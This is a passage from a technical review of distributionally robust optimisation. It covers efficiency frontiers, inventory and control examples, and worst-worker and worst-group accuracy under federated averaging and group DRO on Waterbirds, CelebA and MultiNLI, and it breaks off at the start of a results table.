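A decision is Pareto-optimal if no other decision improves either average loss or sensitivity without worsening the other. Any decision that minimises "average loss + c × sensitivity" for some positive c has this property. If another decision were better on one measure and no worse on the other, its weighted total would be lower, which contradicts the minimisation. Each radius corresponds to a value of c, so raising the radius moves the solution along the frontier of efficient compromises. (The frontier can also help a user to choose a radius.)

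Gotoh and colleagues call the DRO solutions "nearly" Pareto-optimal because the formula leaves out smaller terms, which matter more as the radius grows. For the sets that mix nominal weights with capped ones, there are no smaller terms to leave out, so the solutions lie exactly on the Pareto frontier.

In the two-group example, the frontier gets steeper as sensitivity falls. Cutting the gap between the groups from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the average loss by 0.04. Closing it completely raises the average loss by 0.16, four times as much.

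### Robust to one change, fragile to another

Each uncertainty set has its own measure of sensitivity, and changing a decision can improve one measure while worsening another. Gotoh and colleagues show this with a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. An item costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold items are worth nothing, and each unit of unmet demand costs the shop another 4. The data are 100 simulated demands, each with a 90% chance of coming from a distribution with a mean of 10 and a 10% chance of coming from one with a mean of 100.

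An order of 24 items is best on average, but it leaves a long tail of high costs from the occasional very large demand. A chi-square set penalises the standard deviation of cost, and at a radius of 1.7 it raises the order to 44, which shortens this tail. A capped-ratio set penalises the distance between the mean and the best outcome. At a radius of 0.45 it lowers the order to 18, which worsens the best outcomes and lengthens the tail. The cost therefore has a higher standard deviation under this robust order than under the order of 24, which ignores uncertainty.

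Uncertainty sets do not always conflict this way. In the same paper's portfolio example, with 1,082 months of returns on 30 industry indices, the l1 and capped-ratio solutions each reduced both measures of sensitivity, though each was most efficient at reducing its own measure.

For the shop, a Wasserstein-1 set doesn't change the order over a wide range of radii. An order's sensitivity is the largest change in cost when demand moves by one unit. One sale fewer costs the shop 10 and one more unmet request costs it 4, so the sensitivity is 10 for any order between the smallest and largest demands in the data. A larger radius therefore lowers the guaranteed profit of all these orders equally, by 10 per unit of radius, so the best order and its average profit stay the same. At very large radii the order does change, but to one outside the range of demands in the data, which Gotoh and colleagues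 consider not sensible.

The same kind of set works well when the decision controls how exposed the outcome is to the uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies it to uncertain electricity prices. The cost at each stage is linear in the price, so the worst-case expected cost is exactly the average cost plus the radius times the plant's price sensitivity, which is proportional to its net trade with the market. A larger radius increases the penalty on trading in the objective, and the operator can respond by trading less.

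### When protection is free and when it is expensive

A larger radius does not raise the average loss if one model is best for every group. Suppose A's loss is w² and B's is w² + 0.5, perhaps because B's labels contain more errors. Then w = 0 is the best choice under every weighting, and the average loss is 0.05 at every radius. The guaranteed loss still rises by half the radius, because no model can remove B's extra errors.

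A larger radius also does not increase average loss if ordinary training already gives every group the same loss. That model's worst-case loss equals its average loss, and no other model has a lower average, so none can have a lower worst case.

The increase in average loss also depends on how far apart the groups' best models are. If B's best value is w = d instead of 1, and B's nominal share is b, the average loss is b(1 − b)d² + r²d² until the groups' losses are equal. The second term is the increase, and doubling d quadruples it. Relative to the average loss at r = 0, the increase is r²/(b(1 − b)), which is much larger when B is a small group. A shift of 0.1 raises the average loss by 11% when B is 10% of the data, but by about 101% when B is 1%.

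This conflict exists only because both groups must share a single w. If the inputs revealed the group, a more flexible model could use w = 0 for A and w = 1 for B, and both losses would be zero. Worst-case protection increases average loss the most when the groups need different predictions for inputs that look the same, as in Mohri and colleagues' example of two workers who share one input.

The inventory example shows how steep the frontier can get. With a chi-square radius of 0.114, sensitivity falls about 10%, from 211 to 190 (the paper prints 7.7%). Expected profit falls 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. Raising the order to 44 lowers sensitivity only another 4 points, to 186, but reduces expected profit to 3.3.

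Gotoh and colleagues treat a steep frontier as a reason to change the problem instead of the radius. They let the shop buy an option to return unsold items for 0.75 each, at a fee equal to the option's expected value. With an order of 44, the option lowers sensitivity from 186 to 178 and leaves expected profit at 3.3. A real supplier would probably charge more than the expected value, so the actual gain would be smaller.

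### Bounds for linear quadratic control

The results so far compare a robust decision with the best one for the nominal distribution. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) compares it with the best decision for the true distribution, which the designer does not know. Linear quadratic control steers a system with linear dynamics while keeping its squared deviations and the squared control effort small. The designer has N samples of the random disturbances and uses an uncertainty set of radius ρ around them, measured in type-2 Wasserstein distance, which is based on the square of how far the disturbances move.

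Their bound holds with high probability if the radius is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution:

true cost of the robust controller ≤ (1 + 2α²ρ(2β + ρ)) × cost of the ideal controller.

Here β² is the largest variance of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and 1/α² is the smallest variance of the true disturbances. The bound on the excess cost grows in proportion to ρ when the radius is small and to ρ² when it is large. If both variances are 1, the bound is about 4% at ρ = 0.01, 42% at 0.1 and 600% at 1.

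The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, which is at most the ideal controller's worst-case cost. The formula limits this last quantity, so it gives an upper limit on the extra cost that could be loose. In the two-group example, the same reasoning would give a limit of 0.8r on a cost that is actually r².

Martin and Belgioioso tested the bound on a small unstable system with 14 random disturbances, using sample sizes from 50 to 50,000 and radii from 0.0001 to 2. With large samples, the bound ran nearly parallel to the measured excess cost for radii above about 0.01. The bound often held even when the true distribution lay outside the set. The theoretical sample requirement was far less useful, because it grows as (1/tolerance)^d, where d is the number of disturbances. With 14 disturbances, halving a small tolerance multiplies the required samples by about 16,000.

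As the radius grew from zero, the true cost first fell and then rose with 50 or 100 samples, but rose from the start with larger samples.

### When a small radius lowers the average on new data

No radius can lower the average loss on the training sample below that of ordinary training. But the sample is only an estimate of the distribution that produced it, and ordinary training partly fits noise in the sample. A small radius can reduce this overfitting, as regularisation does by penalising extreme solutions.

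Experiments show this effect with small samples. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), the cost on new data fell and then rose as the radius grew, and with 20 samples the best radius was about 0.02. In *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024), a large radius of 0.5 did best with 2 or 5 samples but had no clear advantage with 10.

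*Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) reports improvements in both expected cost and tail risk in the vast majority of 200 simulated datasets of 50 samples each. However, the radius used for each dataset was the one that minimised the true expected cost, which a real user could not calculate. The results therefore show that a helpful radius usually existed, but not whether a user could have found it.

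Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, explain where such gains come from. A decision based on n samples varies around the best decision. Expected loss curves upwards on both sides of the best decision, so this variation raises the loss on average, by an amount proportional to the curvature and to 1/n. They write the strength of robustness as δ, where a larger δ means more robustness, and find two effects when δ is small:

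- Robustness moves the typical decision away from the best one, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to δ².
- It also changes how much decisions vary and how sharply the loss curves around them. This can raise or lower the loss, by an amount proportional to δ/n.

If we keep only these two effects, the change in average loss is bδ² − aδ/n, where a and b are constants and b is positive. If a is positive, the best choice is δ = a/(2bn), and the gain is a²/(4bn²). Doubling the sample cuts this gain to a quarter but only halves the loss due to variation, so the gain soon becomes a small fraction of a loss that is itself small. If a is negative, any robustness raises the average loss. An *optimistic* method, which optimises for favourable distributions, would then do better on average but be more sensitive.

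The value of a can be negative because DRO makes the reward from a decision less variable, which can require the decision itself to be more variable. The same paper gives an example with ten data points in which the best decision is 1. A small amount of robustness raised the average decision by 0.75 and increased the variance of the decisions from 0.1 to 0.8.

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves a stronger negative result for large samples. The theorem covers any method with a tuning parameter λ that becomes ordinary training at λ = 0, including DRO with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. The error in the method's decision is approximately random sampling noise plus a fixed bias proportional to λ. Excess loss depends on the square of this error, which is the sum of the squared noise that ordinary training also has, a cross term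 that averages zero but adds variability, and a positive term proportional to λ². Lam concludes that ordinary training's expected excess loss is no higher than the method's, apart from a negligible error, however the user chooses λ.

This agrees with the formula above. Lam's theorem describes losses of order 1/n, and the possible gain from robustness is of order 1/n², which is negligible by comparison. It also fits the experiments, where the benefit appeared in small samples and faded in larger ones. Gotoh and colleagues therefore warn that DRO is not guaranteed to improve the average on new data and that any gain is likely to be small. They see reduced sensitivity as the main reason to use it.

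Lam's result holds only for smooth problems in which the number of decision variables stays fixed as the sample grows. A neural network with more parameters than training examples doesn't meet the second condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out a larger gain there. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the sample. In the two-group example, if group B's share rises above 15% after training, the model trained at r = 0.1 has a lower average loss than the ordinary model.

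## How much does the worst worker gain in federated training?

Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the standard way to train one model across many workers. In each round, the server sends out the current model, some or all of the workers take several gradient steps on their own data, and the server averages the models they send back. The resulting model is often accurate on average but does badly on a few workers. In experiments on four datasets, Jiao and colleagues replaced fixed weights with worst-case weights and raised accuracy on the worst worker by 3 to 12 percentage points. They don't report average accuracy, but their other figures limit how far it can have fallen.

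### Why federated averaging leaves some workers behind

Much of the inequality between workers comes from the objective. FedAvg usually weights workers by their number of samples, and these weights stay fixed however badly the model does on a particular worker. When two workers need different predictions for similar inputs, the shared model mostly fits the one with more weight.

The local steps can add to the problem because, between rounds of averaging, each worker's copy of the model drifts towards the solution that suits its own data. The average of these copies may not suit any worker very well. The drift grows with the number of local steps and with the differences between workers' data.

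One remedy is personalisation, which gives each device its own mixture of the shared model and a local one. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* points out that the shared model keeps its weaknesses under this approach, so it adapts poorly to devices that join later. DRO is meant to improve the shared model itself.

### From the full simplex to a limited set

The agnostic method of Mohri and colleagues (2019) trains for the worst worker over the full simplex. It alternates between a gradient descent step on the weighted loss and a step that raises the weights of workers with high losses, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The server has to communicate with workers at every iteration, which is slow when the workers are phones.

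*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* proposes DRFA, an algorithm that communicates less often. The server samples workers using their current weights as probabilities. Each chosen worker runs several local steps and returns its final model, along with a snapshot from one randomly chosen step. The server averages the final models into the next shared model. It also averages the snapshots and sends the result to a new sample of workers, then uses their losses on it to update the weights. It draws this second sample uniformly, so a worker whose weight has fallen to zero can still report a high loss and regain weight.

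For convex losses, T iterations then need about T^(3/4) rounds of communication instead of T, but the error bound shrinks more slowly, as T^(−3/8) instead of T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, 10,000 iterations would take 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, and the error bound would be 0.032 instead of 0.010.

A variant called DRFA-Prox adds a penalty on the weights, such as the KL divergence from a prior weighting. In their algorithm ASPIRE-EASE, Jiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit, the CD-norm set, and let the server update the model without waiting for every worker.

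### One round of ASPIRE-EASE

Each worker keeps its own copy of the model, and the server keeps a consensus model. The server also stores a list of damaging weightings and a number h, which should end up equal to the largest weighted loss on the list. Every stored weighting has a multiplier that controls its influence on training. A round works as follows:

1. **Local update.** An active worker takes a gradient step that lowers its own loss and pulls its copy towards the consensus model. Its current weight scales the first part of the step. If two stored weightings give the worker 0.35 and 0.25, and their multipliers are 0.6 and 0.4, its current weight is 0.31.
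2. **Report.** The worker sends its new copy and its loss to the server.
3. **Server update.** Once enough workers have reported, the server moves the consensus model towards the workers' copies and updates h and the multipliers. A multiplier rises if its weighting gives a loss above h and falls if the loss is below h. The update to h pushes the multipliers towards a total of one, which makes the workers' current weights add up to one as well.
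4. **Agreement.** The active workers receive the new values and adjust a separate set of multipliers that discourage disagreement with the consensus model.
5. **New weighting.** Early in training, the server periodically updates the list with the worst weighting for the latest losses, as described earlier. A new weighting's multiplier starts at zero, so the weighting influences training only after step 3 has raised that multiplier. The server deletes any weighting whose multiplier has been zero for two iterations in a row.

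A stored weighting is called a cutting plane because it rules out values of h that are too low. The server can handle an infinite set of weightings by storing only the few that matter.

In the experiments, the server updated the model every time a worker reported. A slow worker therefore doesn't hold up the others, but the server may choose weights using an old loss from that worker. The convergence proof requires every worker to report at least once within a fixed number of iterations. In their longer 2023 paper, Jiao and colleagues also adjust the number of reports the server waits for as training proceeds.

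### Results with honest workers

Three of the four datasets contain readings from body-worn sensors or phones. SHL covers eight modes of transport, and its six workers differ in where people carried their phones. Person Activity has five workers, one for each participant, and eleven activities. The chest accelerometer dataset has fifteen workers, again one for each participant, and seven activities. For Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, Jiao and colleagues used only pullovers, shirts and T-shirts and gave each class to a different worker. They trained small neural networks on the sensor data and logistic regression on the images.

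The table gives worst-worker test accuracy in percent, as a mean and standard deviation over ten runs. (The same paper also tests backdoor attacks, but all the workers here are honest.)

| Method | SHL | Person Activity | Chest accelerometer | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on one worker | 19.06 ± 0.65 | 49.38 ± 0.08 | 22.56 ± 0.78 | – |
| FedAvg | 69.96 ± 3.07 | 56.28 ± 0.63 | 49.53 ± 0.96 | 66.58 ± 0.39 |
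| ASPIRE with equal, fixed weights | 69.87 ± 3.10 | 56.31 ± 0.69 | 49.81 ± 0.21 | 66.80 ± 0.18 |
| Agnostic (full simplex) | 78.11 ± 1.99 | 58.39 ± 0.37 | 54.56 ± 0.79 | 77.32 ± 0.15 |
| DRFA-Prox (penalty) | 78.34 ± 1.46 | 58.62 ± 0.16 | 54.61 ± 0.76 | 77.95 ± 0.51 |
| ASPIRE-EASE (CD-norm) | 79.16 ± 1.13 | 59.43 ± 0.44 | 56.31 ± 0.29 | 78.82 ± 0.07 |

ASPIRE with fixed weights matches FedAvg to within 0.3 points on every dataset. The worst worker's improvement therefore comes from changing the weights, not from the asynchronous training method.

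Using the full simplex gives 67% to 89% of the improvement from FedAvg to ASPIRE-EASE, depending on the dataset. ASPIRE-EASE adds another 1.0 to 1.8 points. On SHL, this extra gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be chance. On the other three datasets, it is more than five times its standard error.

At least part of ASPIRE-EASE's extra point or two comes from better optimisation and not from a better uncertainty set, although Jiao and colleagues credit the CD-norm set with making better use of the prior weighting. If both methods reached their optimum, a smaller uncertainty set could not achieve a lower worst-worker training loss than the full simplex. Yet ASPIRE-EASE has the lower loss on all four datasets, for example 0.515 against 0.582 on SHL, so the full-simplex runs must have stopped short of their best solution. This happened even on Fashion MNIST (0.696 against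 0.703), where logistic regression has no poor local optima.

The worst worker gained most on Fashion MNIST, the dataset where accuracy under FedAvg varied most across workers. The standard deviation across workers was 10.2 points under FedAvg, and the worst worker gained 12.2 points with ASPIRE-EASE. On Person Activity, the standard deviation and the gain were both 3.1 points.

The worst worker gains little from robust training when the workers' data are similar. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* reports a test of next-letter prediction with 100 workers that held lines from different characters in Shakespeare's plays. FedAvg reached the same worst-worker accuracy as DRFA, probably because the characters' lines are statistically similar. In the same paper's test on census records divided among workers by sex, FedAvg remained less accurate than the robust methods on the worst worker.

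### What happened to average accuracy

Jiao and colleagues plot the worst worker's performance against the budget Γ, which is the radius in ASPIRE-EASE, and find that it improves gradually on all four datasets as Γ increases. They don't plot average performance against Γ. Their appendix gives the number of workers, the network sizes and more worst-case plots, but no average accuracy.

However, the paper reports the standard deviation of accuracy across workers, which limits how far the average can be from the worst accuracy. For N workers with standard deviation s, the average is above the worst accuracy by at least s/√(N − 1) and at most s√(N − 1). It is at the lower limit when all but one of the workers are tied for worst, and at the upper limit when one worker does badly and the rest are equally good. The table shows the averages, in percent, that these limits allow.

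| Dataset | Workers | FedAvg | ASPIRE-EASE | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | 6 | 72.3 to 81.6 | 79.6 to 81.4 | 2.0 |
| Person Activity | 5 | 57.8 to 62.5 | 59.8 to 61.1 | 2.7 |
| Chest accelerometer | 15 | 51.4 to 76.4 | 57.2 to 68.1 | 19.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 | 73.8 to 81.0 | 79.5 to 80.2 | 1.5 |

On three of the four datasets, average accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 2.7 points, and it may have risen. On Fashion MNIST, the change is between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 6.5. With fifteen workers, the limits on this change are too wide to be useful.

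These averages count every worker equally, so an average weighted by the amount of data could behave differently. The calculation also assumes that the printed standard deviations are averages over the ten runs and were computed by dividing by N. Dividing by N − 1 would make the largest possible falls smaller.

The limits apply to one setting of ASPIRE-EASE and don't show how the drop in average accuracy changes with Γ. The training details also omit the Γ and the bounds used for the main results, so those results are hard to connect to the plots. A small drop at an unknown radius could mean that robustness reduces average accuracy only slightly on these data, or that the radius was small.

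*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* plots average accuracy for an experiment in which ten devices each held one class of Fashion MNIST. After 300 rounds, FedAvg still had not reached 50% accuracy on the worst class. Over the first 100 rounds, DRFA's accuracy on all the training data was as good as FedAvg's, while the full-simplex method needed more rounds to reach the same level. This suggests that protecting the worst class lowered average accuracy only a little, but the result covers only training accuracy in the early rounds of a linear model. The experiment also uses DRFA without a penalty, so it does not test any setting between the average and the full simplex.

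### Other methods with one parameter

Several federated methods move between the average and the worst worker without defining an uncertainty set. One is q-FedAvg, by Tian Li and colleagues, which raises each worker's loss to a power:

min over w of Σⱼ qⱼ fⱼ(w)^(s+1) / (s + 1).

The q in the method's name refers to the exponent, but this formula uses s because q already stands for the nominal weights. At s = 0 the objective is the ordinary average. Worker j's weight in a gradient step is proportional to qⱼ fⱼ^s, so a larger s shifts weight towards workers with high losses.

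A tilted loss uses an exponential instead:

min over w of (1/t) log Σⱼ qⱼ exp(t fⱼ(w)).

This is the KL penalty form with λ = 1/t, so a larger t means more robustness. Pillutla and colleagues' superquantile aggregation averages the losses of the worst fraction θ of workers.

The next table applies each method to the earlier example of four workers with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The last column shows what happens if every loss rises by 1, perhaps because all the workers have equally noisy labels.

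| Method | Weights of Workers 1–4 | Weights after every loss rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q-FedAvg, s = 1 | 0.083, 0.167, 0.250, 0.500 | 0.188, 0.219, 0.250, 0.344 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.155, 0.190, 0.232, 0.423 | unchanged |
| Superquantile, θ = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | unchanged |

The weights in q-FedAvg depend on the ratios between losses, so noise that affects every worker makes the method less robust at the same exponent. Tilted weights depend on the differences between losses, so multiplying every loss by ten would change the weights a lot. Superquantile weights depend only on the ranking of the losses, so they avoid both problems, but they can jump when two workers swap places. A parameter value that works well on one task may therefore work poorly on another, particularly with the first two methods.

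*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* compares DRFA with q-FedAvg using exponents of 0.2 on Fashion MNIST, 0.5 on the census data and 0.1 on Shakespeare. These exponents are mild; 0.2 would give the worst worker in the example a weight of only 0.30. On Fashion MNIST, q-FedAvg took about as many rounds as the full-simplex method to reach 50% accuracy on the worst class, and DRFA took fewer. Each experiment uses a single exponent, so the results show relative speed but not how average accuracy changes as q-FedAvg becomes more robust.

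### A separate radius for each worker

All the federated methods above take each worker's recorded data at face value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, instead use the separate balls around each worker's data mentioned earlier. If worker j's ball has radius εⱼ in Wasserstein distance, training solves

min over w of max over p of Σⱼ pⱼ Fⱼ(w),

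where Fⱼ is the largest expected loss under any distribution within εⱼ of worker j's data.

A worker with few samples can now become the worst worker even if its recorded loss is moderate. Suppose Worker 3 has a recorded loss of 0.6 and a large radius, under which its loss can rise to 1.3. Worker 4 has a recorded loss of 1.2, but it has more samples and therefore a small radius, under which its loss can rise only to 1.25. The worst-case weights then go to Worker 3.

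The theory bases each worker's radius on the size of its sample, but the radius shrinks slowly as the sample grows when the data have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and the type-1 Wasserstein distance, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many samples. The guarantee also gets weaker with more workers. If each of five balls independently has a 95% chance of containing its worker's true distribution, the chance that all five do is 77%. Liu and colleagues show that the guarantee can be stronger when workers are similar, because one worker's ball may then contain every worker's distribution.

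When all the balls contain the true distributions, the guaranteed loss exceeds the true loss by at most L(2r + δ). L measures how steeply the loss changes as the data move, r is the largest radius, and δ is the most that any two workers' true distributions can differ. Collecting more data reduces r but not δ. If δ dominates, Liu and colleagues recommend making the workers more alike or restricting the allowed weights.

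Their own method lets the weights range over the full simplex. The radii control how much protection each worker gets against errors in its own data, not how much the worst worker counts relative to the average. To adjust that, a designer would need to add a limit on the weights, such as the CD-norm set.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regression with five workers, who had between 30 and 300 samples each. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error on clean test data was 0.0047 with a separate penalty for each worker (in place of hard radii), 0.0057 with one shared penalty, and 0.0132 with the agnostic method. The test favours their method because they mixed the workers' test data using the final weights from its own training, and a model trained against a particular mixture should do well on it. They don't report the worst worker's error or the error under the nominal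 weights.

The penalties in this test are also puzzling, because they gave the least protection to the worker with the least data, the reverse of what the theory recommends. A larger penalty means less robustness, and the worker with 30 samples had a penalty of 15, while the worker with 300 had a penalty of 2.5.

The method also requires every worker to take part in every round. In a longer follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues remove this requirement by using DRFA's sampling and snapshots. Over T iterations, the error bound shrinks as T^(−3/8), the same rate as DRFA's, but the proof allows fewer local steps between rounds. If constants are ignored, it allows about three for 10,000 iterations, compared with about ten for DRFA, so the extra protection requires roughly three times as many rounds. Liu and colleagues test the new version on simulated demand in six markets, where both the data within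 each market and the mix of markets can shift. Both papers use simulated data, so they don't show how much separate radii would help the worst worker on real devices.

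## How much does the worst group gain, and what happens to average accuracy?

Studies of group-robust classification usually report both average and worst-group accuracy, so the two can be compared directly, which most federated experiments don't allow. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The gains depend on keeping the network from fitting its training data perfectly, because the group weights have almost no effect when the fit is perfect.

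### Ordinary training and group DRO side by side

Like the agnostic method for federated training, group DRO uses the full simplex and alternates between updating the group weights and the model. It updates both after each example, multiplying the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The method requires group labels for training but not for prediction.

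Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the benchmarks include MultiNLI, in which a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. The smallest of the six groups, sentences that follow but include such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

The table also includes a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column shows the points of average accuracy lost for each point the worst group gains over ordinary training.

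| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | – |
| | Equal group weights | 95.1 | 88.0 | 0.08 |
| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.9 | 47.8 | – |
| | Equal group weights | 92.9 | 83.3 | 0.06 |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 0.05 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 | – |
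| | Equal group weights | 81.2 | 64.8 | both fall |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 0.12 |

Equal weights do nearly as well as group DRO on the two image datasets but lower both worst-group and average accuracy on MultiNLI, apparently because training overemphasises the rare group. If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting always gives the same model as DRO. In the earlier example with losses of w² and (w − 1)², equal weights give w = 0.5, which is also the full-simplex solution. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and the same paper constructs a non-convex example with two data points in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting results in 1.0.

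Group DRO can also still help when the chosen groups are partly wrong. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same regularisation.

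### What the exchange rate hides

These rates are averages over the whole range from radius zero to the full simplex. The theoretical frontier gets steeper as the radius grows, so the last points gained for the worst group should lower average accuracy more than the first.

Three Waterbirds models fit this pattern. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with strong regularisation reached 96.6% and 84.6%, and adding an adjustment that favours small groups changed these to 93.7% and 90.5%. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points for each of the first 24.6 points gained on the worst group, and by 0.49 points for each of the next 5.9. However, the models differ in regularisation and the adjustment, not in radius, so they are only indirect evidence about its effect.

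A low exchange rate can also come with many new errors when the worst group is small. In 10,000 Waterbirds images with the training proportions, about 117 show a waterbird on land. If this is the worst group under both methods, the figures in the first table imply that ordinary training gets 42 of the 117 wrong and group DRO gets 10 wrong. Errors on all the other images rise from 258 to 640. Group DRO therefore corrects 32 errors and adds 382, or about 12 new errors for each one it corrects. A similar calculation for CelebA gives about seven.

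Whether this is a good trade depends on how the data will change. Group DRO has the higher average accuracy once waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the data, if the other groups keep their relative sizes. For blond men in CelebA, who are now about 1% of the data, the threshold is between 5% and 6%. A user who expects no such change needs another reason to prefer group DRO, such as fairness to the smaller group.

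When the data shift this much, robust training can raise both average and worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) includes a test on coloured digits in which colour predicts the label during training but the link reverses in the test data. Ordinary training scored 12.9% on average and 3.4% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 74.8% and 73.1%. A quarter of the labels are randomly flipped, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would score only about 75%.

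### Why the radius can have no effect

If a network fits its training data so well that no group's training loss exceeds a small number δ, every weighted average of the group losses lies between zero and δ. The objective therefore changes by at most δ as the uncertainty set grows from radius zero to the full simplex. The weights also multiply the gradients, which are close to zero for examples the network already fits.

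A large network can reach perfect training accuracy without learning to recognise waterbirds on land. It can use the background to classify most images and memorise the 56 exceptions, but it then makes many errors on new images. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on training and test data from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary: training, test (%) | Group DRO: training, test (%) |
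|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0, 60.0 | 100.0, 76.9 |
| | Strong weight decay | 35.7, 21.3 | 97.5, 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 7.1, 6.7 | 74.2, 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9, 41.1 | 100.0, 41.1 |
| | Strong weight decay | 40.4, 37.8 | 93.4, 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 14.2, 25.0 | 85.1, 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9, 65.7 | 99.0, 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 78.6, 66.0 | 83.3, 77.7 |

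With standard regularisation, group DRO gains nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI, but it gains 17 points on Waterbirds. The paper nonetheless describes the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. The Waterbirds gain may occur because the weights still influence training before the model fits the training data perfectly.

Weight decay penalises large parameters. For the strong version, the researchers multiplied the usual penalty by 10,000 on Waterbirds and by 1,000 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one pass through the images, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. Both methods keep the network from fitting every training example, so it gets some wrong, and the group weights influence which ones.

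Regularisation without reweighting lowers the worst group's accuracy. On Waterbirds, strong weight decay cut it from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training, because errors on the smallest group add least to the average loss. Which regularisation works also depends on the model. For the language model on MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but stopping training after 3 passes through the data instead of 20 did.

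In these results, whether group DRO appears to lower average accuracy depends on the baseline. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, group DRO beats ordinary training on both worst-group and average accuracy (96.6% against 95.7% on average). But its average accuracy is 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary training under standard regularisation.

Even a regularised network can overfit a small group. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. The adjustment mentioned earlier adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. At C = 2, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps reducing the small group's training loss even after it falls below the large group's. At C = 4, the algorithm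 focused too much on the small group and harmed the larger ones.

### Two theoretical results on reweighting

A linear model shows why example weights can have no effect on the final model when it fits the training data perfectly. With squared loss, the gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, whatever its weight. If the parameters start at zero, they therefore remain a linear combination of the training inputs. When there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label. Changing the weights changes the path training takes but not the model it reaches, as long as every example has positive weight.

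Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar (2023), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended this argument to very wide networks and to methods that update the weights on training examples as they train, including group DRO. They also found that regularisation helps only when it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data less well, which agrees with the table above.

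Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, identified a different problem, which doesn't require a perfect fit and applies to uncertainty sets that reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the worst case puts as much extra weight as possible on the errors. The resulting error rate depends only on the radius and the original error rate, and it rises with the original rate until it reaches 100%. For instance, if weights are capped at twice their nominal value, error rates of 3% and 5% become 6% and 10%. The classifier with the fewest errors on average therefore also has the fewest in the worst case, whatever the radius.

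Hu and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by restricting the uncertainty set so that all the examples in a group share one weight. If one model spreads its errors evenly and another makes slightly fewer errors but concentrates them in a small group, giving that group more weight can reverse their ranking. Their result also concerns the number of errors, and a model with limited capacity trained on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy can still change with the radius.

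### Retraining only the last layer

One way to address these problems is deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues. It starts with an ordinarily trained network and retrains only its last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned features of the bird as well as the background, but the last layer gives the background too much weight.

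Jo and colleagues compare many methods, using both published results and new runs, and include a version of DFR that uses only training data. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 97.0% on average and 90.2% on the worst group, compared with 97.3% and 62.6% for ordinary training. It lost about 0.01 points of average accuracy for each point gained on the worst group, while group DRO lost 0.16. This suggests that much of the average accuracy group DRO lost on Waterbirds was avoidable. On CelebA, DFR lost more average accuracy per point gained than group DRO did, 0.13 compared with 0.06.

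Both methods are less reliable when the smallest groups have very few examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on sets of 1,000 images in which each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They then applied both methods to these networks. Symmetric datasets had two minority groups and asymmetric ones had one. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural, less extreme proportions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

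| Dataset and misleading feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
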